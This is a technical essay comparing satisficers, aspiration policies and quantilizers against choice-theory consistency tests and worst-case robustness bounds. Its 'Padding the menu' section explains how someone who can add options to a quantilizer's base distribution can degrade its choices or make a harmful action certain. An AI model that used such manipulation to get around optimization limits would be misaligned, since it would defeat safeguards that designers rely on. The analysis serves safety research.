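An agent that maximizes the expected value of min(U, 5) caps the utility of each outcome before averaging, so it rejects the coin flip. The random chooser's choices instead maximize the capped expected utility in the last column, which is averaged first and then capped. This holds on every menu if the chooser takes the best available action when none is acceptable. It therefore ranks lotteries consistently, but not by expected utility, because the score of a gamble is not always the average of the scores of its outcomes.

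Decision theorists would say that the random chooser violates independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. If an agent prefers A to B, independence requires it to prefer a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C. The random chooser prefers a sure 10 to a sure 0. If C is also 10, the first coin flip always gives 10, and the second gives 10 or 0 with equal chance. The random chooser is indifferent between the two flips. This can leave it worse off by its own standards, since it might take the second flip when the first is never worse and half the time gives it something it prefers.

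The critic's argument also fails with a random utility model over outcomes. Whatever utility function the agent draws, the value of the coin flip lies midway between those of the sure 0 and the sure 10, so the coin flip can be among the best options only if those two tie. If ties almost never occur, as these models usually assume, the agent would almost never take the coin flip, but the random chooser takes it a third of the time. The critic would have to assume that the agent often draws a function that gives 0 and 10 the same value, yet always refuses the sure 0 for no reason.

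Capping utility first, so that the agent maximizes the expected value of min(U, 5), may restore the fit, but in practice it gives up most of the randomness. Suppose three plans yield 10 with probabilities of 99.9, 99.8 and 99 percent, and 0 otherwise. Their expected capped utilities are 4.995, 4.99 and 4.95, so the agent always takes the first plan, however strange it is. An agent that chooses at random among plans whose expected utility meets the threshold would accept all three. Exact ties are common among guaranteed outcomes but rare among gambles, so an agent with a threshold on outcomes still pursues the last fraction of a percent.

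A threshold on the probability of success avoids that competition but brings back the conflict. If the agent accepts any plan with at least a 90 percent chance of an outcome worth 5 or more, it accepts both a sure 10 and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of 10 and a 10 percent chance of 0. An exact fit again requires v(0) = v(10), even though the agent rejects a sure 0.

### Thresholds on whole policies

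An agent that makes a series of decisions can apply its threshold to the expected total reward of its whole policy. In reinforcement learning, designers usually define the task with a Markov reward function, which gives a reward for each step based only on the current situation and action. The agent tries to maximize the total.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which sets of acceptable policies a Markov reward function can pick out. In one of their examples, the agent takes action 1 or action 2 in each of two states, and every policy is acceptable except taking action 2 in both states. Suppose the agent visits the two states in turn and the rewards add up. If "1 then 1" and "1 then 2" have equal totals, the two actions earn the same reward in the second state. If "1 then 1" and "2 then 1" also have equal totals, the two actions earn the same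 reward in the first state. Then "2 then 2" has the same total as the other three policies, so any reward function that makes the acceptable policies optimal also makes the unacceptable one optimal.

The agent could still be maximizing a utility function, because one that assigns values to complete outcomes can give 1 to the three acceptable runs and 0 to the fourth. The obstacle here is the step-by-step form of the reward. Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, under which acceptable policies may have different total rewards as long as each has a higher total than every unacceptable policy. A reward function can meet this requirement in the example by giving less reward for action 2 in both states. But an agent that maximized that reward would always take action 1, so the agent that chooses at random still doesn't maximize it.

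Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a more general result that covers policies that randomize. If some policies reach a threshold on expected total reward and others fall short, no Markov reward function ranks the policies only by whether they reach it. Under any Markov reward function, the expected total changes gradually as behavior changes gradually, but the change from failing to passing is abrupt.

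The coin flip argument also applies to utility functions over complete outcomes, with the agent doing the randomizing. Suppose one policy is worth 0 and another is worth 10, and the agent follows the better one with probability p. With a threshold of 5, every mixture with p of at least 1/2 is acceptable. The expected value of any utility function is linear in p, so if it is the same for all the acceptable mixtures, it is the same for every p. Policies that fail the threshold then have the same expected utility as those that pass.

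Sets of acceptable policies are much easier to describe with several reward functions than with one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) shows that a multidimensional reward can characterize every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. As Skalse and Abate explain, a policy is acceptable in Miura's setting if it satisfies constraints on the rewards, and it doesn't have to maximize anything.

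### Aiming for a target

An aspiration policy starts from constraints of this kind. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and three co-authors developed an algorithm for such policies in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. The designer names a quantity, such as profit, room temperature or the number of apples in a kitchen, and sets a target for its expected total. The agent doesn't treat more as better. It needs a model that gives the probability of each action's possible results, and the task must end in a finite number of steps without returning to an earlier state.

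For a single quantity and an exact target, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Working backwards from the end of the task, the agent computes the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach from each state and after each action.
2. In its current state, it gives each action a target of its own. This is the state's target if the action can still reach it, and otherwise the nearest total that the action can reach.
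3. It picks a candidate action by any method the designer likes. If the candidate's target is too low, the agent pairs it with an action whose target is high enough, and if it is too high, with one whose target is low enough. It mixes the two so that their average equals the state's target, giving the candidate as much probability as possible.
4. After acting, it sees which state it is in and sets a new target at the same relative position in that state's reachable range.

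Suppose the target is 5 and the agent can take a sure 4, a sure 8, or a gamble. The gamble leads with equal probability to a choice between 0 and 6 or a choice between 2 and 12. Its expected total can range from 1 (the average of 0 and 2) to 9 (the average of 6 and 12). The three actions therefore get targets of 4, 8 and 5. If the candidate is the sure 4, the agent can mix it with the sure 8, taking the 4 with probability 3/4 and the 8 with probability 1/4, which averages 5. If the candidate is the gamble, the agent doesn't need to mix it with another action because its target is already 5.

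The target of 5 is halfway along the gamble's range of 1 to 9, so the agent aims for 3 if it reaches the menu of 0 and 6, and for 7 if it reaches the menu of 2 and 12. It meets either target by choosing between the two options with equal probability, and the overall average is (3 + 7)/2 = 5. As long as the model is correct and the initial target is reachable, the expected total equals the initial target.

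The guarantee covers only the average, so in this example the agent can end up with 12 or with nothing. The guarantee also doesn't restrict which actions the agent uses, and some choices are terrible. In the four-action example, taking a with probability 2/3 and d with probability 1/3 meets an expected utility target of 7 exactly, but it crashes the market two times in three. The safety of an aspiration policy therefore depends heavily on how it picks its candidate actions.

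*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* suggests several criteria for choosing among acceptable actions, including low variance in the total, similarity to a default policy learned from humans, and avoiding states from which the agent could throw its surroundings into disorder. The paper also advises against maximizing scores on these criteria. It proposes combining them into one penalty and making each action's probability fall exponentially as its penalty rises, which is Luce's rule with weights based on safety.

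The full algorithm handles several quantities at once. A shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The target is a region instead of a number, and so is the set of reachable totals. The algorithm approximates the reachable region with a simpler shape whose corners are the results of a few reference policies. The computation grows linearly with the number of possible transitions between states. The reference policies don't have to come from an exact model, and preliminary experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can find them.

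A designer can also set only a minimum for the expected total, which makes the agent a satisficer at the start. But the acceptable range usually shrinks from step to step, and its upper end can drop below the highest total the agent could still reach. From then on, the agent is no longer a satisficer, because the maximum is no longer acceptable.

### The target on three menus

An aspiration policy fails the test of exact fit across menus even when every result is certain. In this example, the policy has a target of 5 and faces three menus in turn, each with two outcomes. The algorithm assumes a reachable target, so the designer replaces an unreachable one with the nearest total the agent can reach.

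- From 0 and 6, it takes 6 with probability 5/6 and 0 with probability 1/6, for an average of 5. An exact fit requires v(0) = v(6).
- From 0 and 10, it takes each half the time, so v(0) = v(10).
- From 6 and 10, the nearest it can get to 5 is 6, so it always takes 6. This requires v(6) > v(10).

The first two menus require all three utilities to be equal, and the last requires them to be unequal. Unlike the random chooser with a threshold on expected utility, this agent has no consistent ranking of its options.

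With uncertain results, the contradiction arises even when the target is within reach on every menu. The earlier example needed a menu where the target was out of reach, because a function that gives 1 to an outcome of exactly 5 and 0 to everything else fits the other two. Suppose instead that the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a fair coin flip between 0 and 10. Only the coin flip averages 5, so the agent always takes it, and an exact fit requires v(10) > v(0). But when the agent chooses between a sure 0 and a sure 10, it takes each half the time, which requires v(10) = v(0). No utility function over outcomes fits both menus.

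A random utility model does fit the original three menus. The agent would draw one of three rankings, and the table shows what it would take under each.

| Ranking drawn, best first | Probability | From 0 and 6 | From 0 and 10 | From 6 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 10, 0 | 1/2 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 6, 0, 10 | 1/3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0, 6, 10 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The frequencies match exactly, so an agent can fit a random utility model without maximizing any single utility function. But the model may not fit when the menu has all three outcomes. The agent could then reach its target by mixing 0 and 6 as before, which the table would also predict, or by taking 0 and 10 half the time each. If it does the latter, adding 0 to the menu of 6 and 10 raises the probability of 10 from zero to 1/2, which violates regularity and rules out every random utility model. Whether the critic can use random utility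 therefore depends on how the designer has the agent choose among mixtures that meet the target.

The agent still maximizes something on all of these menus. It picks a distribution of actions whose expected total is as close to 5 as possible, which is the same as maximizing a worst-case objective, the lower of the expected values of U − 5 and 5 − U. This score applies to the distribution as a whole, so the agent has a reason to randomize that no expected utility maximizer has. On the menu of 0 and 6, always taking 6 misses the target by 1 and always taking 0 misses it by 5, so only a mixture can have an expected total of 5.

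## Sampling from the top fraction of a distribution

A quantilizer's cutoff for a good enough action depends on which other actions are available and how much base probability they carry. If the base distribution is uniform and the designer rescales it to each menu, the q = 1/2 quantilizer takes b half the time from the full menu but never from the menu of only a and b. The utility of b is 8 on both menus, and the smaller menu omits only two options that the agent never took from the full one.

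If only d is unavailable, each remaining action has base probability 1/3. The top half of the distribution then consists of all of a's 1/3 and 1/6 from b, so the agent takes a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3. The probability of b therefore rises from 0 to 1/3 to 1/2 as worse options become available.

### Two consistency conditions

Contraction consistency, which the economist Amartya Sen called property α, requires that an option acceptable on one menu stay acceptable on every smaller menu that includes it. For example, the fastest runner in a country is also the fastest in her home town. Any agent that maximizes a single utility function over outcomes satisfies the condition, because removing options can't add a better one. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) illustrates a violation with a diner who picks apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies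 after learning that crème caramel is also available. The quantilizer also violates the condition, since it might take b from the full menu but never from the menu of a and b.

The quantilizer also violates regularity, because adding c and d makes it more likely to choose b. Every random utility model satisfies regularity, as *Choosing to Rank* (2018) notes, so no such model can fit the quantilizer.

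*Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) shows that, for a finite set of options, one utility function fits an agent's acceptable sets on all menus if and only if those sets satisfy contraction consistency and strong expansion. Strong expansion requires that if any option from the original menu is acceptable after the menu grows, every option that was acceptable before remains acceptable. The quantilizer also violates this condition. From a menu of b, c and d, it chooses b two thirds of the time and c one third of the time, but when a is added, it still sometimes chooses b and never chooses c.

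Luce's rule doesn't describe a quantilizer either. Above the cutoff, a quantilizer chooses in proportion to fixed base probabilities, which resemble Luce's weights. But the result from Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also requires one fixed ranking, and no fixed ranking picks out the quantilizer's top half on every menu.

These failures also occur at values of q other than 1/2. With n equally likely options of different utilities, no single utility function over outcomes fits exactly across menus for any q above 1/n and up to 1 − 1/n. For the four actions, this range is above 1/4 and up to 3/4. At 1/4 or less, the agent takes the best action on every menu, and above 3/4 it might take any action, so a constant function fits. With a thousand options, the only exceptions are values of q up to 0.001 or above 0.999.

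The quantilizer's choices still fit Tyson's theory, which covers agents who accept every option that reaches a threshold that may differ from menu to menu. The quantilizer's threshold is 8 on the full menu and 10 on the menu of a and b. MIRI calls quantilization a formalization of satisficing, which is accurate if the threshold can vary between menus. An observer who saw the agent's choices on enough menus could also recover its ranking of the actions, because the agent never takes an action while rejecting a better one that has nonzero base probability.

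In Tyson's own example, four options are worth 0, 1, 2 and 3. The agent accepts all but the worst from the full menu, but accepts only the best when the worst is removed. Tyson attributes this to limited perception, because people overlook differences on a long menu that they would notice on a short one. This can't explain the behavior of a quantilizer, which ranks a above b on both menus. It takes b because its designers told it to spread its choices over part of the base distribution.

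### Where the missing probability goes

A critic might attribute this result to rescaling the base probabilities. When c and d are removed, the designer could instead give their base probability to doing nothing, a default action that is always available and has a utility of 0. People who would have done c or d might well do nothing instead. The base probabilities of a, b and doing nothing are then 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the agent takes a and b equally often, as it did on the full menu.

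This change restores both contraction consistency and regularity, since removing an action never lowers another action's rank. The agent's choices still don't fit a utility function. Without a, the agent picks b and c half the time each, which requires them to have equal utility, but its choices from the full menu require b to have more.

A random utility model doesn't fit either, although it takes more menus to show this. The agent takes d half the time when the only alternatives are doing nothing and one of a, b or c, and never takes d when two of a, b and c are available. In a random utility model, d must therefore rank above both a and doing nothing with probability 1/2, and the same holds with b or c in place of a. No two of these three events can occur together, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, but they add up to 3/2.

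Block–Marschak sums provide a general test of whether any random utility model fits a set of choice probabilities. *Dynamic Random Choice* (Li, 2021) traces the test to work from 1959. Each sum adds and subtracts choice probabilities to find how often a random utility model would have to rank an option above one group of options and below all the rest. A model fits only if no sum is negative, and work from 1978 and 1986 showed that this condition is also sufficient. For d ranking above doing nothing but below a, b and c, the sum is 1/2 − 3/2 + 0 − 0 = −1, so no random utility model fits.

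A base distribution that copies people may follow neither rule. People sometimes show the attraction effect, which *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) discusses, and a quantilizer with q = 1 would copy it. At lower values of q, the effect would shift the cutoff in ways the designer might not foresee, so the designer needs to specify how γ responds to the menu.

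### Accepting anything close to the best

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested measuring how far an action falls below the best score instead of where it ranks. His agent chooses at random among the actions whose utility is within a set percentage of the highest available. A quantilizer can let in many mediocre actions if the base distribution contains few good ones. Armstrong expected his variant to do this less often, but to be left with only harmful actions more often. This happens in the four-action example, where 5 percent slack puts the cutoff at 9.5, so the agent always takes a and crashes the market, as a maximizer would. It accepts b only with slack of 20 percent or more.

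Suppose the available options have utilities of 9.5 and 9.1, again with 5 percent slack. The cutoff is 95 percent of 9.5, or 9.025, so the agent accepts both. If an option worth 10 is added, the cutoff rises to 9.5, and the agent accepts 10 and 9.5 but no longer accepts 9.1.

Contraction consistency holds here. Removing options can lower the best available score but never raise it, so any remaining action that met the old cutoff also meets the new one. Strong expansion fails, however, and no utility function over outcomes fits these choices. It would have to assign 9.5 and 9.1 equal value to fit the choices from the pair, but assign 9.5 a higher value to fit those from the menu of three.

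This is because closeness doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. The agent treats 10 and 9.5 as equally acceptable, and also 9.5 and 9.1, but it rejects 9.1 when 10 is available. Van Rooij (2011), in *Revealed preference and satisficing behavior*, derives orderings like this, called semi-orders, from the idea that people satisfice instead of optimizing. In a semi-order, one option ranks above another only if it is better by a noticeable margin.

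A critic can fairly say that Armstrong's agent maximizes something weaker than a utility function. On every menu, it accepts exactly the options that no available option beats by more than the permitted margin, and whether one option beats another by that margin doesn't depend on the menu. No such fixed relation can describe the choices of the q = 1/2 quantilizer with a rescaled base distribution. A fixed relation would guarantee contraction consistency, meaning that an option accepted from one menu is also accepted from any smaller menu containing it, and this quantilizer violates that condition.

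The variant's choice frequencies don't fit a random utility model either. If the menu is 9.5, 9.2 and 9.1, the agent takes each a third of the time. If 10 is added, the agent stops choosing the two lowest options and takes 10 and 9.5 half the time each. The probability of 9.5 has risen from 1/3 to 1/2, which violates regularity. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) covers agents that first select a set of acceptable options and then divide their choices among them by weights. It shows that whenever the sets are not those of a utility maximizer, some weights produce a violation.

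Armstrong's rule also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. Adding 100 to every utility doesn't change an expected utility maximizer's choices. Under Armstrong's rule, however, the cutoff becomes 104.5, which is 5 percent below 110, so the agent would then accept 109.1 as well as 110 and 109.5. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the utilities, so the shift doesn't affect it.

### Agents that choose only once

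A designer might have the agent compare complete policies at the start and choose one permanently. The agent would then only ever face one menu, so a test that compares choices across menus seems irrelevant. If each policy led with certainty to a different result, a utility function that takes only the values 0 and 1 would fit the agent's choice exactly.

But few policies have certain results. Suppose the agent has four equally likely policies, which lead to a sure 10, a sure 8, a coin flip between 10 and 2, and a sure 2. The coin flip has an expected utility of 6. With q = 3/4, the agent takes each of the first three policies a third of the time and never takes the sure 2. By the coin-flip argument from the random chooser, a utility function v fits this behavior exactly only if v(10) = v(8) = ½v(10) + ½v(2). Then v(2) equals v(10), which makes the sure 2 just as good as the policies the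 agent takes, so no utility function over outcomes fits, even on this one menu.

A single menu doesn't always rule out an exact fit. At q = 1/2 the agent takes only the sure 10 and the sure 8, which fits a function that assigns 1 to both of those outcomes and 0 to the outcome 2. Whether an exact fit exists depends on how many policies the agent accepts compared with the number of possible outcomes. An exact fit requires all the accepted policies to have equal expected value, and each one adds an equation that the utilities must satisfy. Once the agent accepts as many policies as there are outcomes, only a constant function remains, unless some of the equations are redundant. An agent that sorts its results into ten outcomes and accepts thousands of policies will therefore almost never have an exact fit. An exact fit always exists if each policy leads to a unique outcome.

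### Writing the menu into the outcome

*Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen 1993) argued that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Sen therefore doubted that conditions like contraction consistency can test rationality on their own. One of his examples is a modest guest who avoids the largest slice of cake. Offered a small slice and a medium one, the guest takes the small one. If the host adds a large slice, the guest takes the medium one. These choices violate contraction consistency, but they make sense given the guest's wish to avoid the largest slice.

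The usual reply is that the guest's options were described incompletely. For someone who cares about manners, taking the medium slice is a different outcome when it is the largest one available. A critic can likewise treat b as one outcome on the full menu and another on the menu of a and b, which removes the conflict between the menus.

A function that counts the size of the slice and subtracts a penalty for taking the largest one describes the guest's choice from any plate of cake, including plates the guest has never seen. Sen pointed out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) that preferences can also depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. The function suggests that the guest might be delighted if the host served them the largest slice, and might hope for a still larger one to appear so that they could politely take the one they want.

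A function for the quantilizer can also cover every menu. It gives an action with base probability the value 1 if the actions that score higher have a total base probability below q, and 0 otherwise. But writing this function requires already having the stated utilities, the base distribution and q. The function therefore contains the whole design and gives no predictions beyond those of the design itself. It also doesn't describe anything the agent is trying to bring about. If someone else chose a, the agent's own calculation would put the result at 10 instead of 8, with no deduction for the size of the menu.

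Sometimes the menu carries information. Tyson mentions Sen's example of a visitor who would happily stay for tea but might leave if the host also offers heroin, because the offer reveals something about the host. In that case, "tea" is a different outcome. Nothing similar happens in the four-action example, where the agent's estimates for a and b stay at 10 and 8 when c and d are present.

Another approach keeps the preferences simple and lets the norm depend on the menu instead. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) answer Sen by treating the norm separately from the preference. The chooser takes the best option the norm permits. The guest prefers more cake, but the norm forbids the largest slice. For the quantilizer, the norm would have to forbid everything below the cutoff, and the agent would have to be indifferent between a and b, since an agent that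 preferred a would always take it. The norm alone would then determine which options the quantilizer might choose. With no limits on what a norm may forbid, we could describe any agent this way.

Sen thought that a broad enough theory of maximizing could accommodate preferences about the act of choice. A critic who adopts such a theory can consistently call the quantilizer a maximizer. But the value it maximizes lies in the relation between an action and the menu of available actions, so calling it a maximizer doesn't imply that it will push the world toward some favored outcome. The same is true of calling an agent a maximizer of utility over histories, since some such utility function fits any agent.

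### Menus that never vary

Economic theories of choice commonly assume that an agent has a choice for every possible menu, but real agents face only some menus. A working quantilizer might never face the two menus on which its choices conflict, in which case one utility function would fit everything it did.

Removing one option can be enough to expose the conflict. If only a is removed from the full menu, the agent with a rescaled base distribution takes b and c, so they must have equal utility, but the full menu requires b to have more utility than c. Removing only b causes the same problem with a and c. Removing only c or only d does not, because the agent still takes only a and b. A trading agent would therefore reveal the conflict the first day its best strategy was unavailable.

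The critic has a better case if outcomes never recur. A profit of 8 on Monday might count as a different outcome from a profit of 8 on Tuesday, especially when the description includes everything else that happened on those days. If no outcome appears on two menus, the critic can make a separate 0/1 function for each menu and join them into one. The combined function fits the whole record if each menu has an exact fit of its own.

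Tyson quotes a warning about this kind of success from the choice theorist Hans Herzberger, who called it "gerrymandered satisfaction" of a theory's requirements. The agent passes only because the menus on which it would fail are missing. Economists who study people often have to accept such gaps, but the designers of a quantilizer can delete an action from the menu and run the program again. The gaps matter even less for a design that nobody has deployed. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on a forum where much of this work appeared, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design, so the relevant menus are hypothetical ones.

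### Padding the menu

Because the cutoff moves with the menu, anyone who can add poor options and give them base probability can make a quantilizer choose worse without changing its utility function. With q = 1/2 and equally likely options, the agent's expected utility is 10 on the menu of a and b and 9 on the full menu. If someone adds four more options worth 1 each, the top half of the eight options is a, b, c and one option worth 1. The expected utility falls to 6, the same as choosing at random from the original four. Adding eight more options worth 1 each lowers it to 3.5.

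The danger is greatest when the program counts candidates instead of weighting them. If someone adds 9,000 worthless candidates to the thousand that a 0.1-quantilizer has drawn, the best tenth of the 10,000 is the original thousand. The agent then picks at random from those, so it no longer optimizes at all.

Adding options can also make a crash more likely. If someone adds four slightly different versions of a to the full menu and all eight options are equally likely, five of them crash the market. These fill the top half, so the probability of a crash rises from 1/2 to 1. A designer can cause this by accident by treating trivial variations as separate actions, each with its own share of base probability.

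Adding options has almost no effect if their total base probability is small compared with q. Suppose a million worthless actions with a combined base probability of 0.001 are added to the full menu. The original actions keep 0.24975 each, and the agent with q = 1/2 takes a and b with probability 0.4995 each and c with probability 0.001. Its expected utility falls from 9 to about 8.996. If the new actions all scored higher than a instead, the agent would take one of them with probability 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. At q = 0.001, these higher-scoring actions would fill the entire top fraction.

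The other designs respond differently to the same interference. A random chooser with a fixed threshold ignores any addition that scores below the threshold, though additions just above it will dilute its choices. Armstrong's variant also ignores poor additions, but in the four-action example, one action with a mistaken utility of 20 raises the cutoff to 19 and excludes every other action. A quantilizer would take that action with probability at most its base probability divided by q. MIRI acknowledges that quantilization depends strongly on how designers specify γ, and that specification includes who can add to it.

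### The rules and the four standards

The table compares the rules discussed so far. The last column shows whether a random utility model matches how often the agent takes each option. For the quantilizers, n is the number of options, and the base distribution is uniform over each menu.

| Rule | Weak fit | Exact fit on one menu | Exact fit across menus | Fit of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
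| Expected utility maximizer | yes | yes | yes | yes, if no options tie |
| Random chooser, fixed threshold, certain results | yes | yes | yes, with min(U, t) | yes |
| Random search, fixed threshold, certain results, any option can come first | yes | yes | yes, with min(U, t) | yes, if the distribution of search orders is the same for every menu |
| Random chooser, threshold on expected utility, uncertain results | yes | not always | no | no, without contrived ties |
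| Aspiration policy | yes | yes, if results are certain | no | depends on how it chooses among mixtures |
| Armstrong's variant | yes | yes, if results are certain | no | no |
| Quantilizer, q above 1/n and up to 1 − 1/n | yes | yes, if results are certain | no | no |
| Quantilizer, q = 1 | yes | yes, with a constant | yes, with a constant | yes |

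## What a quantilizer does maximize

No single utility function over outcomes fits a quantilizer's choices from every set of available actions, but its rule exactly solves two maximization problems. First, it gets the highest expected utility possible for an agent that isn't allowed to make any action much more likely than the base distribution does. Second, with the right q, it gets the best guaranteed result for an agent that suspects its utility function is wrong and plans for the worst case. In both problems, the agent has a reason to randomize, which an ordinary expected utility maximizer never has.

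### Why a maximizer gains nothing by mixing

Let P(x) be the probability that an agent takes action x, and let U(x) be the expected utility of x. The agent's expected utility is the sum of P(x)U(x) over all available actions. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so mixing two ways of behaving averages their expected utilities. If one has an expected utility of 10 and the other 8, following each half the time has an expected utility of 9. An average never exceeds the highest value in it, and equals that value only if every value with positive weight is equally high. A mixture is therefore optimal only if every way of behaving that it uses with positive probability is optimal.

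*Infrafunctions Proofs* reaches the same result by shifting probability between actions. If an agent sometimes takes an action that is worse than another, it can raise its expected utility by shifting that probability to the better action. The quantilizer with q = 1/2 takes b half the time, and shifting that half to a would add ½ × (10 − 8) = 1 to its expected utility of 9. So an agent that samples among unequal actions never maximizes its own U, unless something prevents the shift.

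Adding a bonus for familiar actions doesn't make a maximizer randomize. Suppose the base distribution gives a, b, c and d probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and the designer adds ten times the base probability to each utility. The totals are 11, 14, 7 and 2, so the agent always takes b. Each action still has a single score, and the expected total is still linear in the probabilities of the actions. *When to use quantilization* notes that algorithms that combine a reward with a score for imitating people also tend to settle on one fixed action, whatever weight the designer gives to imitation.

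### Filling the best actions to their caps

Suppose instead that the agent can take each action x with probability at most γ(x)/q. These caps add up to 1/q, which is at least 1, so some distribution always satisfies them. The agent tries to maximize expected U within these caps.

To maximize expected utility under these caps, an agent should give the best action as much probability as its cap permits, then do the same for the next best, and continue until the probabilities add up to 1. If a distribution leaves one action below its cap while giving some probability to a worse action, moving a little probability from the worse action to the better one respects the caps and raises expected utility. An optimal distribution, therefore, has every action above some cutoff at its cap and every action below the cutoff at probability 0, which makes it a q-quantilizer. Actions tied at the cutoff can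 share the remaining probability in any way the caps allow.

With q = 3/8 and a uniform base distribution, the cap on each action's probability in the four-action example is (1/4)/(3/8) = 2/3. Action a gets 2/3 and b gets the remaining 1/3, as before.

Taylor's version of this result starts from the cost bound, which implies the caps on each action's probability because the entire cost could come from a single action. Changing q trades expected utility against how much the quantilizer may concentrate its choices.

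| q | Cap on each action | Highest expected utility within the caps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 6 |
| 3/4 | 1/3 | 7.67 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 9 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 10 |

*When to use quantilization* describes quantilizers as forming a Pareto frontier, where an agent can't increase its expected U without weakening its guarantee.

A critic could call the quantilizer an ordinary maximizer whose options are the permitted distributions over actions. The agent's original U then accounts for its choice every time. This is a much better description than a 0/1 function written after the fact, because it uses the utilities the designers supplied and predicts what the agent will do when the options change. But it builds the randomness into the options. When q is 1/2, no permitted distribution takes action a for certain. Unlike a shopper who can't afford an expensive coat, the agent is able to take a every time,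 and only its own design prevents it.

### Preparing for the worst utility function

The caps look arbitrary until one asks what would justify them. One answer is that the agent's utility function might be wrong. Suppose the agent knows only that the true function V is close to U on average over the base distribution:

Σ γ(x)|U(x) − V(x)| ≤ ε.

An imagined adversary picks V from all the functions that satisfy this inequality, and the agent wants the distribution with the highest expected value in the worst case. The number ε acts as the adversary's budget. Lowering the value of x by an amount h uses up γ(x)h of the budget and costs the agent P(x)h. Each unit of budget therefore does P(x)/γ(x) units of damage, and the adversary does best by spending everything on the action with the highest ratio. Raising any value would only waste budget. The agent's worst-case objective is

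E[U] − ε × (the highest value of P(x)/γ(x)).

If the agent might take an action that γ excludes, the adversary can lower that action's value for free and without limit.

Now fix the highest ratio at 1/q. The penalty is then ε/q however the agent arranges its probabilities, so it should get as much expected U as it can within the caps, and the q-quantilizer does that. Write M(q) for its expected utility, which is the mean utility of the top fraction q of the base distribution. The worst-case value is

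M(q) − ε/q,

and the best agent overall is the quantilizer whose q makes this number as high as possible. (If q is smaller than the base probability of the best action, the ratio can't reach 1/q. But then the agent simply maximizes, as a quantilizer with a slightly larger q would.) Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states a guarantee of the same form for hidden losses that average at most k over human demonstrations, and credits Taylor with it and with the proof that no other strategy guarantees more.

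In the four-action example, let ε be 1.5. Each action has base probability 1/4, so the adversary can lower the value of any one action by 6. Always taking a guarantees only 10 − 6 = 4. Splitting evenly between a and b guarantees 9 − 3 = 6, because the agent suffers the damage only half the time. Spreading over a, b and c guarantees about 5.67, and imitating the base distribution guarantees 4.5. The best choice is the even split between a and b, which is the quantilizer with q = 1/2.

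The calculation is tidier with many actions. Suppose that the utilities of actions drawn from γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then runs from 1 − q to 1, so M(q) = 1 − q/2, and the agent has to maximize

1 − q/2 − ε/q.

The derivative is −1/2 + ε/q², which is zero when q = √(2ε). For ε = 0.005, this gives q = 0.1. The accepted actions average 0.95, the penalty is 0.05, and the guaranteed value is 0.90. If the agent also has a completely safe option worth 0, such as doing nothing, it should take that option when ε exceeds 1/2, because no quantilizer can then guarantee a positive value.

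The guaranteed value of 0.90 equals the utility at the cutoff because one of the adversary's best replies is to cut every utility above 0.9 down to 0.9. The actions affected make up a tenth of the base distribution and lose 0.05 each on average, so the cut uses exactly 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The agent then faces min(U, 0.9), the same kind of capped function that describes the random chooser with a fixed threshold. All the accepted actions are equally good under this function, so the agent loses nothing by mixing them. It still needs this particular mixture, because if it concentrated on a few actions, the adversary would lower the utility of those actions instead.

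### A fixed error means a changing q

In the worst-case problem, ε is fixed and we solve for q. If the utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, and ε is still 0.005, the best q drops from 0.1 to about 0.03. The agent should be more selective because it has more to gain from choosing well, while the error bound is unchanged. A quantilizer with q fixed at 0.1 would not adjust. This value is optimal for an ε of 0.005 on the narrow scale and 0.05 on the wide one, so a designer who fixes q in effect assumes that errors grow with the range of the utilities.

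The two kinds of agent also respond differently when the available actions change. Suppose ε = 1.5 and c and d are removed, so a and b each have base probability 1/2. Always taking a guarantees 10 − 3 = 7, while taking a and b equally often guarantees 9 − 1.5 = 7.5. The agent with a fixed ε therefore still takes a and b equally often, but the quantilizer with q fixed at 1/2 now takes only a.

Nobody has a dependable way to find ε. *Embedded Agency* asks how one would estimate the expected error at all. Rare but enormous mistakes are especially hard to account for. An action with a base probability of one in a million and an error of 5,000 accounts for all of ε = 0.005 by itself, and a designer who checked a thousand randomly drawn actions would miss it 99.9 percent of the time. In the discussion of *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, an essay on worst-case objectives for agents, one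 commenter objects that the bound hides most of the difficulty, because measuring how well the trusted behavior does would require running it many times, and those runs would include its most dangerous behavior.

### Scores for whole distributions

*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, an essay by an author writing as Diffractor, places the quantilizer in a much larger class of agents. In place of expected utility, it allows any concave score for distributions, meaning that a mixture scores at least as high as the weighted average of its parts' scores. The highest-scoring distribution can therefore be a mixture. Diffractor calls these scores infrafunctions and hopes to use them to design agents that would still want to randomize if they could rewrite themselves.

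Every worst-case objective is concave. The adversary must choose one V against a mixture of distributions but could choose a different V against each distribution separately, so the mixture scores at least as well as the weighted average of its parts. The converse also holds under some technical conditions. The graph of a concave function lies on or below each of its tangent planes, and its height at every point is that of the lowest plane there. A plane over the space of distributions is the expected value of some function. Any concave score is therefore the lowest expected value over some set of functions, even if it wasn't designed with worst cases in mind.

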